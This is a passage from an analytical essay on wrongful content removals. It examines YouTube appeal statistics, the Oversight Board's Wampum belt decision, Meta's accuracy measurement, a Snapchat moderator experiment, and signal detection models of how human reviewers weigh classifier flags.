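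The 161,000 reinstatements are therefore compatible with very different numbers of wrongful removals. If half of all wrongful removals ended in reinstatement, there were about 322,000 of them that quarter, or 3% of all removals. If one in ten did, there were 1.6 million, or 14%. If 3 in 100 did, there were about 5.4 million, or nearly half. The Financial Times, as quoted by Nieman Lab (2020), said a "significant proportion" of the removed videos broke no rules, but this doesn't narrow the range much.

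Comparing the two quarters of 2020 is safer than estimating the error rate in either one. If wrongly removed videos were equally likely to be reinstated in both quarters, their number roughly quadrupled and their share of all removals roughly doubled, whatever that likelihood was. The share could have stayed the same only if wrongly removed videos had become about twice as likely to be reinstated. More generous appeal reviewers might explain part of such an increase, but YouTube says it removed more permitted videos, at least in extremism and child safety.

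To measure the error rate properly, experts would have to recheck a random sample of removals, including those that nobody appealed. EU law now requires platforms to publish error indicators for their automated tools.

### How much of this applies to hate speech?

Very little of the 2020 surge was hate speech. Social Media Today put removals of "hateful or abusive" videos at about 80,000 between April and June, or 0.7% of the total. For the previous quarter, YouTube reported over 100,000 removals for hate and harassment combined, so the two numbers can't show whether hate-speech removals rose or fell. The 2020 appeal figures cover all categories together. The 0.7% may also be less reliable than usual, because there were fewer reviewers to assign the reasons for removals.

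Separate figures for hate speech are available for late 2023, long after the lockdown. These are YouTube's worldwide numbers for October to December.

| Category | Videos removed | Share appealed | Overturn rate | Reinstated per 1,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful or abusive | 181,409 | 12.5% | 12.7% | 15.9 |
| Misinformation | 171,828 | 7.0% | 9.1% | 6.4 |
| Harassment and cyberbullying | 444,342 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 3.4 |
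| Violent extremism | 365,112 | 6.1% | 4.1% | 2.5 |
| Harmful or dangerous | 3,536,816 | 2.5% | 9.7% | 2.4 |
| All removals | 9,012,232 | 3.9% | 8.2% | 3.3 |

YouTube overturned 12.7% of the hate-speech removals that were appealed, somewhat above the average of 8.2%. But people appealed hate-speech removals about three times as often, so YouTube reinstated nearly five times as many videos per 1,000 removed. Reviewers may make more mistakes with hate speech, or creators may be more determined to fight that accusation.

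### What prior review caught and what it missed

The most direct evidence about prior review comes from ordinary quarters. YouTube says that in each one its reviewers examine millions of automatically flagged videos and find that they break no rules. If "millions" means at least two million, reviewers cleared at least about a quarter of the flagged videos in late 2019, when YouTube removed about 5.3 million videos that its classifiers had detected first. Two million is also around 50 times the number of videos restored on appeal in the first quarter of 2020. Some of the cleared videos may have broken the rules, but only an implausible number of such mistakes would change these estimates much.

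Appeals are a poor replacement for human review before removal. The owner has to notice the removal and object to it, and the video stays offline in the meantime. Even with additional staff, YouTube's appeals process restored 161,000 videos in the lockdown quarter, far fewer than the millions of flagged videos that reviewers normally clear.

Human review before removal also missed some errors. YouTube reinstated 23,471 videos in the last quarter of 2019, before the pandemic, and 29,360 in the last quarter of 2023. Some of these had probably been removed automatically, since YouTube says only that moderators "may" review a flagged video before its removal. But the company stresses the need for human judgement most for hate speech, and it still reversed 2,883 hate-speech removals in the last quarter of 2023. A reviewer had very likely already looked at some of those videos and agreed with the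 classifier.

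## The wampum belt post: two reviewers confirm a wrong flag

In August 2021, two Facebook reviewers in turn judged an artist's post about the fate of Indigenous children to be hate speech. No user had complained about it, and Meta later agreed that it broke no rule. Platforms rarely explain how a particular wrongful removal happened, but the Oversight Board's *Wampum belt* decision reconstructs this one from Meta's answers to the Board's questions.

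### From posting to restoration

Makers of wampum belts, a North American Indigenous art form, weave shells into images that record stories and agreements. The belt in this post was about Kamloops, a former boarding school for Indigenous children in British Columbia, where leaders of the Tk'emlúps te Secwépemc First Nation had announced the discovery of unmarked graves that May. The Canadian government estimates that at least 150,000 Indigenous children attended such schools, which forbade them to express their own culture.

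The Indigenous artist called the belt "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man". The phrase comes from Richard Henry Pratt, the army officer who set up the first federal boarding school for Indigenous children in the United States, and it sums up the policy behind these schools. The artist posted a picture of the belt with its title in quotation marks, then listed the scenes, with names such as "Theft of the Innocent" and "Bring Our Children Home", and explained what wampum belts are for. At the end, the artist apologized to survivors for any pain and wrote that the "sole purpose is to bring awareness to this horrific story".

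The next day, two classifiers assessed the post. One analysed the content and gave it a low confidence score for hate speech. The other estimated from contextual signals that many people might see the post. Because hate speech does more harm when it spreads widely, Meta's software sent the post to a reviewer in the Asia-Pacific region, who removed it the same day, after more than 4,000 views and 50 shares.

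The artist appealed, and a second reviewer in the Asia-Pacific region also judged the post to be hate speech. The artist then took the case to the Oversight Board, whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta, although its recommendations do not. After the Board selected the case, Meta reviewed the post again, called the removal an "enforcement error" and restored the post on 27 August. Meta didn't notify the artist until 30 September, two days after the Board had asked to see the notification.

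### A doubtful flag on a popular post

On this evidence, the content classifier came closer to the right answer than either reviewer. Its result was uncertain, and the system left the decision to a person, which is how human review is supposed to work. Facebook (2021) had said earlier that year that it typically began removing content automatically only when the software was at least as accurate as its reviewers.

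Choosing posts by their likely audience changes what reviewers see, though. Suppose one post has a 20% chance of being hateful and an expected 50,000 viewers, and another has a 90% chance and 1,000 viewers. The first represents 10,000 expected views of hate speech and the second only 900, so a platform that wants to limit exposure has good reason to review the first one sooner. But if reviewers confirm 90% of hateful posts and wrongly remove 5% of harmless ones, as assumed for the Twitter queue, about 18 of every 100 removals would be wrong among posts like the first, compared with fewer than one in 100 among posts like the second.

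The Oversight Board raised the same concern without doing the arithmetic. It said that sending posts to review because they are popular can limit the spread of harmful material, but also puts powerful art that counters hate at greater risk of removal. The Board asked Meta for information to judge the classifier and its thresholds. Meta keeps classifiers' predictions for at least 90 days, but said it had too little time to prepare the material. As a result, nobody outside the company knows how low the classifier's confidence was, or how often flags of this kind are right.

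### Why did both reviewers get it wrong?

Meta could not say specifically why the error happened twice, and its moderators do not record their reasoning for individual decisions. Any account of the two reviewers' reasoning is therefore an inference, but some accounts fit the known facts better than others.

Meta's policy allowed people to quote hateful words only if they made their intent clear. In internal guidance called Known Questions, Meta told moderators to err on the side of removing hate speech when the intent was unclear, and warned that even a clear statement of intent would not always be enough. The Board found little advice there on telling counterspeech from hate speech, and knew of none on art that quotes hateful words. This would explain why a reviewer in doubt removed the post, but not why the reviewer was in doubt, since the artist had stated the purpose outright. The Board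 thought the intent would have been clear even without that statement, from the quotation marks, the story and the artist's evident sympathy with the victims.

Lack of time could explain the doubt. The hateful words were in the title and the statement of purpose came at the end, so a hurried reviewer might never have read that statement. The Board worried that reviewers had too little time or training to apply policy allowances properly. But its decision doesn't give the time either reviewer spent on the post, so this explanation remains a guess.

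The Board also thought it possible that reviewers in the Asia-Pacific region knew less about the oppression of Indigenous peoples in North America. Meta replied that reviewers didn't need the history to decide correctly, because the post itself said it was raising awareness. Meta was right, but the history would still have helped, because a reviewer who recognized Pratt's slogan would have seen at once that it was a quotation, without having to work that out from the punctuation and the rest of the text.

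The phrase "Kill the Indian" is the best-supported explanation for the mistake. Meta told the Board that the phrase counted as violent speech against an ethnic group, which is in the most serious tier of its hate-speech rule. The same three words could raise a classifier's score and mislead two reviewers who never spoke to each other. The errors would then be correlated, like those in the Twitter estimates.

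Automation bias may also have played a part, but this is unproven. The first reviewer confirmed a wrong flag despite clear evidence against it on the screen, which is what the bias would produce, but a reviewer who skimmed the post or applied the guidance too strictly would have done the same. If the reviewer could see the score, it was a reason to doubt the flag, because it was low. If not, the only remaining influence was knowing that the post had come up as suspected hate speech. To separate the bias from a plain misreading, Meta would have had to show the same post to some reviewers with a flag and to others without one.

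Two errors in a row don't show that such errors are common. Users can appeal a removal to the Oversight Board only after Meta's own appeals process has left it in place, so the Board rarely sees mistakes that the first appeal corrected. When the Board shortlists a case, Meta reviews its decision again. The Board reported that Meta found its original decision wrong in 51 of the 130 cases shortlisted up to the end of 2021, and in 14 of 20 in the first quarter of 2022. In four of those 14, Meta had wrongly left a post up. The Board deliberately picks difficult cases, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary moderation, but they do suggest that a more careful review often changes the decision.

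### Errors without a classifier, and without distance

Two of the suspected causes were absent from a case the Board decided in June 2022. An Instagram account about queer life in Arab culture had posted pictures of Arabic words used to insult effeminate men, and explained that the aim was to reclaim them. Two users, not a classifier, flagged the post within hours, both for sexual content. One reviewer left it up, and another removed it as hate speech. A third reviewer restored it on appeal. Then another user reported it as hate speech, a fourth reviewer removed it, and a fifth rejected the second appeal. Meta later accepted that the post was allowed.

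All five reviewers were fluent in Arabic, and three of them misjudged the post. Neither a classifier's suggestion nor ignorance of the language can have caused these mistakes. As in the wampum belt post, the author had used offensive wording for a harmless purpose.

The case also shows how additional reviews can make things worse. Each report led to a separate decision, and a single reviewer could remove the post each time. The tram post discussed earlier had a 41% chance of being wrongly removed by any one reviewer. If three people reported it separately, the chance that at least one review led to removal would be about 79%. Having several reviewers protects a harmless post only if they must agree before it is removed. Otherwise, every report adds to the risk, and people who dislike a post can keep reporting it.

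Many reviewers can also agree on the opposite mistake. In a case from Croatia, an edited cartoon portrayed ethnic Serbs as rats without naming them. The Oversight Board reports that human reviewers, all Croatian speakers, decided about 40 times that the cartoon broke no rule. Meta eventually decided that it violated the spirit of the hate-speech policy, though not the letter, and removed it.

The rule itself may explain such agreement. Meta (2022) says it tells ordinary reviewers to act on direct attacks and leaves implicit hate speech to specialists, who see posts on escalation. Reviewers who look for explicit attacks will tend to allow implied insults and act on explicit phrases, even quoted ones. If so, the Croatian reviewers and the two who read the wampum belt post made opposite errors for a similar reason. Meta favours such a rule because it makes decisions consistent across thousands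 of reviewers.

### Why nobody could count these errors

Meta could not say how often its reviewers remove counterspeech such as the wampum belt post. It regularly checked the accuracy of its hate-speech enforcement against expert reviewers' decisions, but it had no separate figure for posts that fall under a policy allowance. It also told the Oversight Board that it had done no specific research on how wrongful removals affect artistic expression or Indigenous users.

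Meta's data had this gap because reviewers marked each post only as violating or non-violating. If they cleared a post because it condemned hate speech, they did not record that reason, so the data did not distinguish the cleared counterspeech from a holiday photo.

| | Removed by reviewers | Cleared by reviewers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9,800 | 1,200 | 11,000 |
| Counterspeech | 150 | 100 | 250 |
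| Other harmless posts | 50 | 8,700 | 8,750 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

Precision after review is 98%, and reviewers wrongly remove only 2.2% of all harmless posts they see, but they remove 60% of the counterspeech. If better training cut that share to 30%, precision would rise only to 98.7%, and a company that tracked only precision might conclude that the training had achieved nothing.

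Rechecking the removals would supply only part of the missing information. Experts who reread 1,000 removed posts would find about 20 errors and could see that about 15 of those were counterspeech. To learn what share of counterspeech reviewers remove, the experts would also need to know how much of it reviewers clear, and the cleared counterspeech is mixed in with 10,000 other posts labeled "non-violating".

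Meta explained why it did not collect the labels in its January 2022 reply to the Board, posted on its page about the case (Meta, 2023). Recording why a post is harmless would take reviewers longer, so they would review fewer posts, and they would need training to choose the categories consistently. Meta's automated systems did not identify allowances either, so a test would need a large set of posts for which policy experts had agreed on each answer individually.

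These are good arguments against labelling every post, but a sample would be enough. With 400 expert-labelled examples of counterspeech, Meta could estimate a 20% error rate to within about four percentage points. Finding the examples would take the most work. If one cleared post in a hundred were counterspeech, as in the table, experts would have to read about 40,000 cleared posts to collect 400. Searching for likely candidates would reduce the reading but make the sample less representative.

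### Should the second reviewer know about the first?

The reviewer who handled the artist's appeal did not know it was an appeal. Meta kept both the complaint and the first verdict from appeal reviewers because it believed the information would bias them. The Oversight Board wondered whether the information might instead lead to more nuanced decisions, and recommended that Meta run an experiment to find out.

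A second reviewer who knows a colleague's verdict may defer to it, and hiding the verdict keeps the two judgements separate. But a reviewer who knows that the post's author disputes the removal has a reason to read to the end and look for an innocent meaning. The two effects are hard to separate, because anyone who learns that an author is appealing against a removal also learns what the first reviewer decided. In this case, the second reviewer was not shown the first verdict and still made the same mistake.

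A useful test would have to count both harmless posts that stay removed and hateful posts that are restored. Suppose 100 of 1,000 appealed removals were wrongful. Reviewers who don't know about the appeal might reverse 50 of the wrongful removals and 5% of the 900 correct ones (45). Reviewers who do know might look harder for reasons to restore posts, and reverse 70 of the wrongful removals but also 15% of the correct ones (135). They would restore 20 more harmless posts and 90 more hateful ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the platform weighs the two errors.

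Meta replied that it had already researched the matter, and described two experiments. In June 2018 it let users appeal a second time and explain themselves in a text box. The reviewers knew that someone had already reviewed the content. Only 2% of the information users provided supported overturning the original decision. More often, people disagreed with the rules or denied breaking them. Many comments were fragments or expressions of anger, and reviewers could not always verify the relevant ones.

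The 2% is based on what users wrote, not on how many appeals succeeded or how accurate the reviewers were. Meta did not report a comparison with reviewers who did not know about the earlier decision, so the experiment leaves the Board's question open. The users were also appealing for the second time, so the easiest mistakes to catch may already have been corrected.

In December 2020, Meta let users choose a reason for their appeal from a menu, such as that Facebook had misunderstood the context or intent of their post, and add an optional explanation. Meta concluded that such context could affect the outcome of appeals, but it gave no figures, and a changed outcome is not necessarily more accurate. Meta was again testing the value of the user's explanation, although the Board had also asked about the effect of telling reviewers that a decision was contested.

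In early 2022, Meta (2022) nonetheless classified the recommendation as work it already did and announced no further updates. A year later, the Oversight Board noted in its tracker that Meta had published nothing to show that it had carried out the recommendation.

Meta continued its work on users' explanations, and by February 2023 it was testing a menu of six reasons for appeals, including satire, self-defence, a misspelling and "to raise awareness, educate or protest" (Meta, 2023). The last of these would have suited the artist well. Choosing it could direct a hurried reviewer to the sentence that mattered, although it would add no fact that was missing from the post.

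People who post hate speech can choose the same reason, so its usefulness depends on how much more often honest users choose it. If 60% of people with wrongly removed counterspeech chose "to raise awareness" and 10% of those with correctly removed posts did, the choice would multiply the odds that a removal was wrongful by six. If both groups chose it equally often, it wouldn't change the odds. Meta was also concerned that many users don't know the exceptions and that extra steps might confuse them or discourage them from appealing.

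Until 2022, Meta generally reviewed appeals in order of arrival. Late that year it began to rank them by how likely a mistake was and how serious it would be. It also gave more reviewing capacity to High Impact False Positive Override, a system that selects possibly mistaken removals for additional human review. After trials in ten languages, Meta reported that this system was overturning several times as many decisions as before.

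### What Meta measured afterwards

The Board had also asked Meta to measure how accurately reviewers apply the hate-speech allowances, and whether reviewers' location affects their accuracy. In May 2022, Meta expected to finish an accuracy assessment by the end of the year, using a new system that would record which allowance applied to a post (Meta, 2022).

Three months later, Meta reported the results of a narrower test and closed the recommendation as complete. It had given reviewers at five sites around the world 20 samples of hate-speech content from one of its busiest markets and collected 3,000 responses. Accuracy varied by no more than about 5% between sites, and the differences were not statistically significant. Meta still had no labels for the allowances, so it had tested hate-speech decisions in general.

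The result is some evidence against a large overall effect of location, but it is of little use for judging posts like the wampum belt. The 3,000 responses concerned only 20 pieces of content. Suppose two of the 20 were counterspeech, and reviewers at a distant site misjudged those two 50 percentage points more often than local reviewers did. Their overall accuracy would be only five points lower, roughly the size of the variation Meta described as small. Testing the Board's question would require many examples of counterspeech that depend on local history, and reviewers from both inside and outside the region.

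Meta added that the precision of its hate-speech enforcement was consistently very high, and offered to show the Oversight Board the figures in confidence. It had been less open in an earlier case about a different rule, when it refused to give the Board its separate error rates for moderators and automation. Enforcement can have high precision and still remove most counterspeech, as the invented table shows.

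The missing labels were a solvable problem. In February 2023, Meta expected to explore tags that reviewers could use to mark posts they cleared under a different allowance, the one for news reporting about dangerous organizations. In May, Meta (2023) was training reviewers on a revised version of that rule and still exploring classifiers to track the allowance. Meta could have tried the same approach for hate speech, at least on a sample.

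In September 2024, the Board ruled on three posts that made criminal allegations against whole nationalities. One of them, a reply calling all Israelis criminals, had taken much the same route as the wampum belt post. According to the Board's *Multiple Case Decision*, automated systems sent it to human review and Meta then removed it. This time the Board agreed with the removal. The same procedure can give a right or a wrong result, and single cases can't show how often it gives each. The Board asked Meta to publish its audits of human and automated hate-speech enforcement in a form that allows comparison across languages or regions.

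Meta agreed only in part. In *Criminal Allegations Based on Nationality* (2024), it promises to give the Board confidential global figures and says it will consider breaking them down by language and region. If global accuracy falls below a minimum, Meta begins targeted investigations, which may look at single regions or languages. A small group of users could therefore lose most of its counterspeech without lowering global accuracy enough to trigger an investigation.

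Other changes may have reduced errors directly. Meta audited its slur lists in 22 countries that held elections in 2024, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Taking harmless words off a list prevents some wrong flags, but it doesn't help someone who quotes an actual slur.

*H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025) describes a change at Meta that is more relevant to the wampum belt. The company invested further in Dynamic Multi-Review, a system that collects several reviewers' judgements on the same content. Its most specialized reviewers continue to handle highly sensitive posts related to activism, journalism and other nuanced speech. In one use of the system, from 2023, at least three reviewers had to agree before Meta added content to the banks that software uses to find and remove copies. If a post's title misleads all three reviewers, a specialist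 with time to read the post would help more. But a person or classifier has to recognize the post as art or protest and send it to the specialist before an ordinary reviewer takes it down.

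## The Snapchat experiment: professional moderators judging reported posts

Only an experiment could show whether a flag sways reviewers like the two who judged the wampum belt post, but most researchers have to test students or people recruited online. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested 25 working moderators at Snapchat, a messaging and social media app, mainly to find out whether explaining a flag makes moderators faster. They also measured accuracy, including on harmless posts with misleading explanations.

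### One post, three displays

Each moderator judged 2,400 English posts from a public research dataset, 800 in each of three displays. One display showed only the post. Another added the rule that the post allegedly broke. The third tagged the post's words. For example, in a comparison of immigrants to parasites, it would tag "immigrants" as "target" and the rest as "dehumanising comparison". The order of the displays varied, and no moderator judged the same post twice.

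Moderators saw the same statement above every post, that it "has been reported as potentially harmful", and then the question of whether it violated the policy. Of every 800 posts, 640 were hateful and had correct explanations, 80 were hateful and had wrong explanations, and 80 were harmless. The post-only display had the same mix of posts but no explanations.

Calabrese and colleagues made the wrong explanations plausible because they feared that silly ones would teach moderators to ignore all explanations. For harmless posts, they either invented a tag or deleted the one marking the writer's disagreement. In one example, which is the same kind of post as the one about the tram, the writer repeats an insult to women and answers it with "Shut up". The correct explanation tags "Shut up" as a negative stance, while the wrong one tags only the insult and its target. A moderator who looked only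 at the words tagged in the wrong explanation would see an attack.

### Eighteen seconds per post

The moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds on each post. Tagged words saved 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, after the researchers controlled for post length and differences between moderators. Displaying the rule made no measurable difference to the time. Most moderators said afterwards that they had looked at the rule only when in doubt, whereas 60% had used the tags consistently.

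Moderators' speeds varied widely. In the post-only display, the fastest took 6.58 seconds per post and the slowest 45.03. Tags made nine of the 25 moderators significantly faster and three slower. Those three may have been slower because they were still getting used to the material, since all of them had started with the tags and nearly half of the moderators found the posts different from their usual work.

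Over eight hours of uninterrupted reviewing, the tags would save about 35 minutes. A platform could use that time to review some 125 more posts or to let moderators read the difficult ones properly. These moderators took 18 seconds per post, half the time allowed per reading in the Twitter audit's simulation. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, 18 seconds is enough for about 70 words. That covers most tweets, but at this pace a reviewer might not reach the end of a longer post, where the maker of the wampum belt put the statement of purpose. This experiment can't show whether more time would reduce errors, because the moderators chose their own pace (though they knew that the researchers were timing them).

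### An accuracy score that hides the false-positive rate

When moderators saw only the post, they each got between 585 (73.13%) and 737 (92.13%) of 800 answers right. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy overall, on harmless posts, or on hateful posts with wrong explanations.

A moderator who answered "violation" every time would have scored 90%, only two points below the most accurate moderator, so these scores are less impressive than they look.

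The paper doesn't report the reviewers' false-positive rate, which is the figure we need for wrongful removals. An appendix plots each moderator's accuracy on the 80 harmless posts but prints no values, and the overall scores set only loose limits. The most accurate moderator made 63 mistakes, so their false-positive rate could be anywhere from zero to 79%, depending on how many of those mistakes concerned harmless posts. The least accurate moderator made 215 mistakes, at least 135 of which must have been hateful posts judged harmless, since there were only 80 harmless posts. That person was clearly not confirming every report, but their false-positive rate could still be anywhere from zero to 100%. Calabrese and colleagues released the anonymised individual judgements, so other researchers could calculate the rates.

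Even then, the ground truth would be open to question because it comes from crowdworkers, while platforms usually treat professional moderators' decisions as correct. Some of the recorded mistakes may therefore be cases where the moderator knew the policy better than the crowdworkers did. The researchers reduced the mismatch by reviewing posts labelled "not hateful" and relabelling those that contained threats or abuse against people, which Snapchat forbids whatever group the target belongs to. A moderator who tried out the task scored 93% in every display, so the two sets of standards can't differ much. But with only 80 "harmless" posts, a few wrong labels could distort the false-positive rate. If eight of those posts really broke the policy, a perfect moderator would appear to have a false-positive rate of 10%.

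### Did the moderators resist the wrong labels?

Misleading tags did not make moderators measurably worse at judging harmless posts, which is mildly reassuring. In other research, wrong explanations have changed crowdworkers' minds, so experience may help people resist a bad suggestion. Several survey comments support this idea, with moderators stressing that the tags were a guide and that they still had to read the post for context.

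The experiment could still have missed small effects. Each display yielded 2,000 judgements of harmless posts, and a test of that size would usually miss a rise in the false-positive rate from 5% to 6%. In the Twitter queue of 3,200 posts, such a rise would add about 31 wrongful removals to the estimated 153.

A more serious problem is that moderators were told that someone had reported every post they saw. If this made them more inclined to find a violation, it did so in all three displays, so comparing the displays would not reveal the effect. The experiment can therefore show what an explanation adds to a flag, but not what effect the flag has on its own.

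*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), a study of advertising, includes the kind of comparison missing here. AI models flagged possible defects in AI-generated video ads, and five reviewers accepted or rejected the findings. They accepted 75% of the findings about wrongly depicted products, although only 46% of the flags from the model that looked for these errors were correct according to labels made without seeing its output. One reviewer marked far fewer scenes than a colleague when the findings were hidden, but almost as many as the others when they were visible. This looks like deference to the AI, but the flags could also have drawn attention to real defects that people had overlooked. The study is also weak evidence about hate-speech review because it involved only five people reviewing product videos.

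### When it makes sense to believe the flag

If moderators lean towards confirming flags, they are not necessarily lazy or biased, because a flag from an accurate classifier is evidence that a post is hate speech. Signal detection theory provides a way to calculate how far a reviewer should lean.

*Fairness On The Ground* (2021), a paper from a large technology company, applies the theory to people who label posts for bullying. A reviewer accumulates evidence for and against a violation while reading, and decides to remove the post if the evidence passes a personal cut-off called the criterion. The reviewer's sensitivity, written *d*′, measures how well that evidence separates violations from harmless posts. Two equally sensitive reviewers can make quite different errors if one needs more evidence than the other to remove a post.

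Let *L* be the evidence ratio: how many times likelier the evidence would be if the post were hateful than if it were harmless. As in the Twitter estimates, the odds before reading are *p* to (1 − *p*), where *p* is the queue's base rate, and reading multiplies them by *L*. A reviewer who wants to keep the expected cost of errors as low as possible should therefore remove the post when

*L* > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) · (cost of a wrongful removal / cost of a miss)

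*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives the same rule for anyone who receives a yes-or-no alert from a machine. For a flagged post, *p* is the precision of the flags.

If the two errors are equally bad and 90% of the queue is hateful, the ratio needed is 1/9, so the reviewer should remove a post unless the evidence favours harmlessness by more than nine to one. If only 10% of the queue is hateful, the ratio is 9, and the reviewer should remove a post only if the evidence favours hate speech by more than nine to one. The same reviewer can therefore rightly remove a post in the first queue and leave it up in the second. If a wrongful removal is five times as bad as a miss, the required ratios rise to 5/9 and 45.

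The reviewer assumed for the Twitter queue confirms 90% of hateful posts and wrongly removes 5% of harmless ones. In the standard model, the evidence from harmless posts and from hateful posts forms two bell curves of equal width, with their centres *d*′ standard deviations apart. These rates imply a *d*′ of about 2.9. The table shows how the error rates change if the reviewer keeps this sensitivity but moves the criterion to the best place for each queue, treating both kinds of error as equally bad.

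| Base rate in the queue | Evidence ratio needed | Hateful posts confirmed | Harmless posts removed | Misses per 1,000 posts | Wrongful removals per 1,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1/9 | 98.7% | 23.8% | 12 | 24 |
| 50% | 1 | 92.8% | 7.2% | 36 | 36 |
| 10% | 9 | 76.2% | 1.3% | 24 | 12 |
| 4.5% | 21 | 66% | 0.6% | 15 | 6 |

With the original criterion, the reviewer would make 95 errors per 1,000 posts in the 90% queue (90 misses and 5 wrongful removals). Leaning towards confirmation would cut total errors to 36 and raise accuracy from 90.5% to 96.4%, but it would increase wrongful removals to 24.

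A reviewer who adapted fully to the Twitter queue (bottom row) would remove about 96 hateful tweets and 19 harmless ones, instead of the 130 and 153 estimated earlier with a fixed false-positive rate. If reviewers learn how often the flags are wrong and become more cautious, the earlier estimate of harmless tweets removed is too high, but those reviewers would also miss more hate speech.

*Fairness On The Ground* explains that the rule also works in reverse. From a reviewer's error rates and the base rate, one can calculate how bad a miss would have to be, relative to a wrongful removal, for those errors to be the best available compromise. A reviewer who confirmed 90% of the hateful posts in the Twitter queue and wrongly removed 5% of the others would be acting as if a miss were about 12 times as bad as a wrongful removal. In the queue where 90% of posts are hateful, the same error rates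 would imply that a wrongful removal was about 15 times as bad as a miss. A platform could use this calculation to check whether its reviewers' priorities match its own.

### Why unusual harmless posts suffer

A careful reviewer can still clear the post about the tram. In a hypothetical queue of 900 hateful and 100 harmless posts, 40 posts put a slur in quotation marks, 10 of them hateful and 30 harmless. The quotation marks are 27 times as common among the harmless posts as among the hateful ones. They change the odds from 9 to 1 in favour of hate speech to 3 to 1 against, so a reviewer who notices them and gives them their full weight will clear the post, while one who misses them will go by the original odds and remove it. High precision therefore makes it more important to notice the unusual detail, but gives a hurried reviewer less reason to look for it.

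Reviewers may also count the same evidence twice. Meyer and Kuchar's calculations assume that the machine's information is unrelated to the person's among hateful posts, and likewise among harmless ones. In moderation this is often false. Suppose a classifier flags posts mainly because they contain slurs. Selecting for slurs has already raised the share of hateful posts to 90%, and nearly every post in the queue contains one, so seeing a slur should not change the odds. A reviewer who treats it as new evidence, worth a factor of ten, would put the odds that the post is hateful at 90 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. After taking the quotation marks into account, the reviewer would still favor removal by more than 3 to 1.

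*Fairness On The Ground* warns that the model gives wrong answers when posts fall into three groups (obviously violating, obviously benign and truly ambiguous), as they seem to in many hate-speech queues. The model also cannot distinguish a difficult post from a rushed reviewer, since both appear as low sensitivity. An extension that includes decision time, which moderation software already records, might separate the two.

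### What people do when the base rate changes

The rule describes an ideal reviewer. Real people generally move their criterion in the recommended direction but not far enough. Meyer and Kuchar found this pattern, which psychologists call "sluggish beta", across decades of experiments. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) similarly found that laboratory participants who were poor at a task relied too little on a system that was much better at it. In a precise queue, such under-reliance would protect some harmless posts but cause more misses.

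Even an incomplete shift can be large. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal, knowing what proportion of each block was cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them. When 90% were cancerous, they called more than half of the normal cells cancerous.

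Majority votes among seven students made both of these error rates worse. This follows arithmetically, because if each person has a 55% chance of misjudging a normal cell, a majority of three independent people will misjudge it 57% of the time. Additional reviewers help only if each is more likely than not to judge that type of post correctly, which may not be true for counterspeech in a very precise queue.

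Most of the other evidence concerns rare targets, such as weapons in luggage. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The average effect is probably somewhat exaggerated, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when unimpressive results go unpublished. The comparisons were also between low and medium base rates, so they are weak evidence about a queue in which nine posts in ten are hateful. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* casts doubt on simply extending the pattern to frequent targets. In its experiments, frequent targets did not produce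 more false alarms, although false alarms were so few that an effect may have been hard to see.

Other experiments found a shift in the opposite direction. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked people whether each of 1,000 dots was blue. As blue dots became rarer, participants began to call purple dots blue, even when the researchers paid them to stay consistent. When blue dots became more common, participants called fewer dots blue. In the experiment closest to moderation, participants judged written research proposals and rejected more of the ambiguous ones as clearly unethical proposals became rarer.

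If moderators behaved like this, a precise queue would make them more lenient towards borderline posts. In queues like Twitter's, reviewers who had seen little real hate speech might start to mistake merely rude posts for it.

Feedback explains much of the contradiction. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot experiment with and without feedback on whether each answer was right. When blue was rare, people called fewer dots blue with feedback and more without it. The researchers suggest that feedback alerts people to their false alarms, while people without it notice only that they keep saying "no" and may compensate by saying "yes" more often.

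Professionals follow part of this pattern. In Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, 21 medical professionals and 25 novices judged blood cells without being told how many were cancerous. With feedback, both groups became more cautious about reporting cancer when it was rarer, though the effect was smaller for professionals. Without feedback, neither group changed significantly. *When experience does not promote expertise* also found that experienced security staff still showed base-rate effects when they checked identity documents.

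Moderators fall somewhere between these conditions. They seldom learn at once whether a decision was right, and without that feedback people shifted the opposite way or not at all. But moderators know that they are reading suspected hate speech, and people who know the base rate tend to follow it even without feedback. A moderator who believes that most flags are right will probably lean towards confirming them, but this is an inference from studies of dots, cells and luggage. Calabrese and colleagues kept the share of hateful posts at 90% throughout, so their experiment can't confirm it. A direct test would place the same harmless posts in queues with different base rates, with and without the sentence saying that someone had reported them.

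Reviewers may also carry habits from one queue to another. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found that people who had received feedback while targets were rare remained cautious in the next set of images, however common targets were in that set. Those who had received feedback while targets were frequent were more willing to report one. Facebook's reviewers work on several queues, so someone who moves from a queue where most flags are correct to one where many are wrong could confirm flags too readily.

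Platforms could use the same effect to protect harmless posts. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a medical labelling app that mixes images with known answers into the work and gives feedback only on those. Of the other images, 20% showed cancerous cells. Raising the share of cancerous cells among the known images from 20% to 50% made people miss fewer of them in the rest. In a hate-speech queue where most flags are correct, platforms should instead add harmless posts to the known examples, ideally quotations and counterspeech, and tell reviewers immediately when they condemn one. Reviewers would probably let through more hate speech as a result, and it would take a test on moderators to find out how much more.

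## Experiments with classifier scores, highlighted words and explanations

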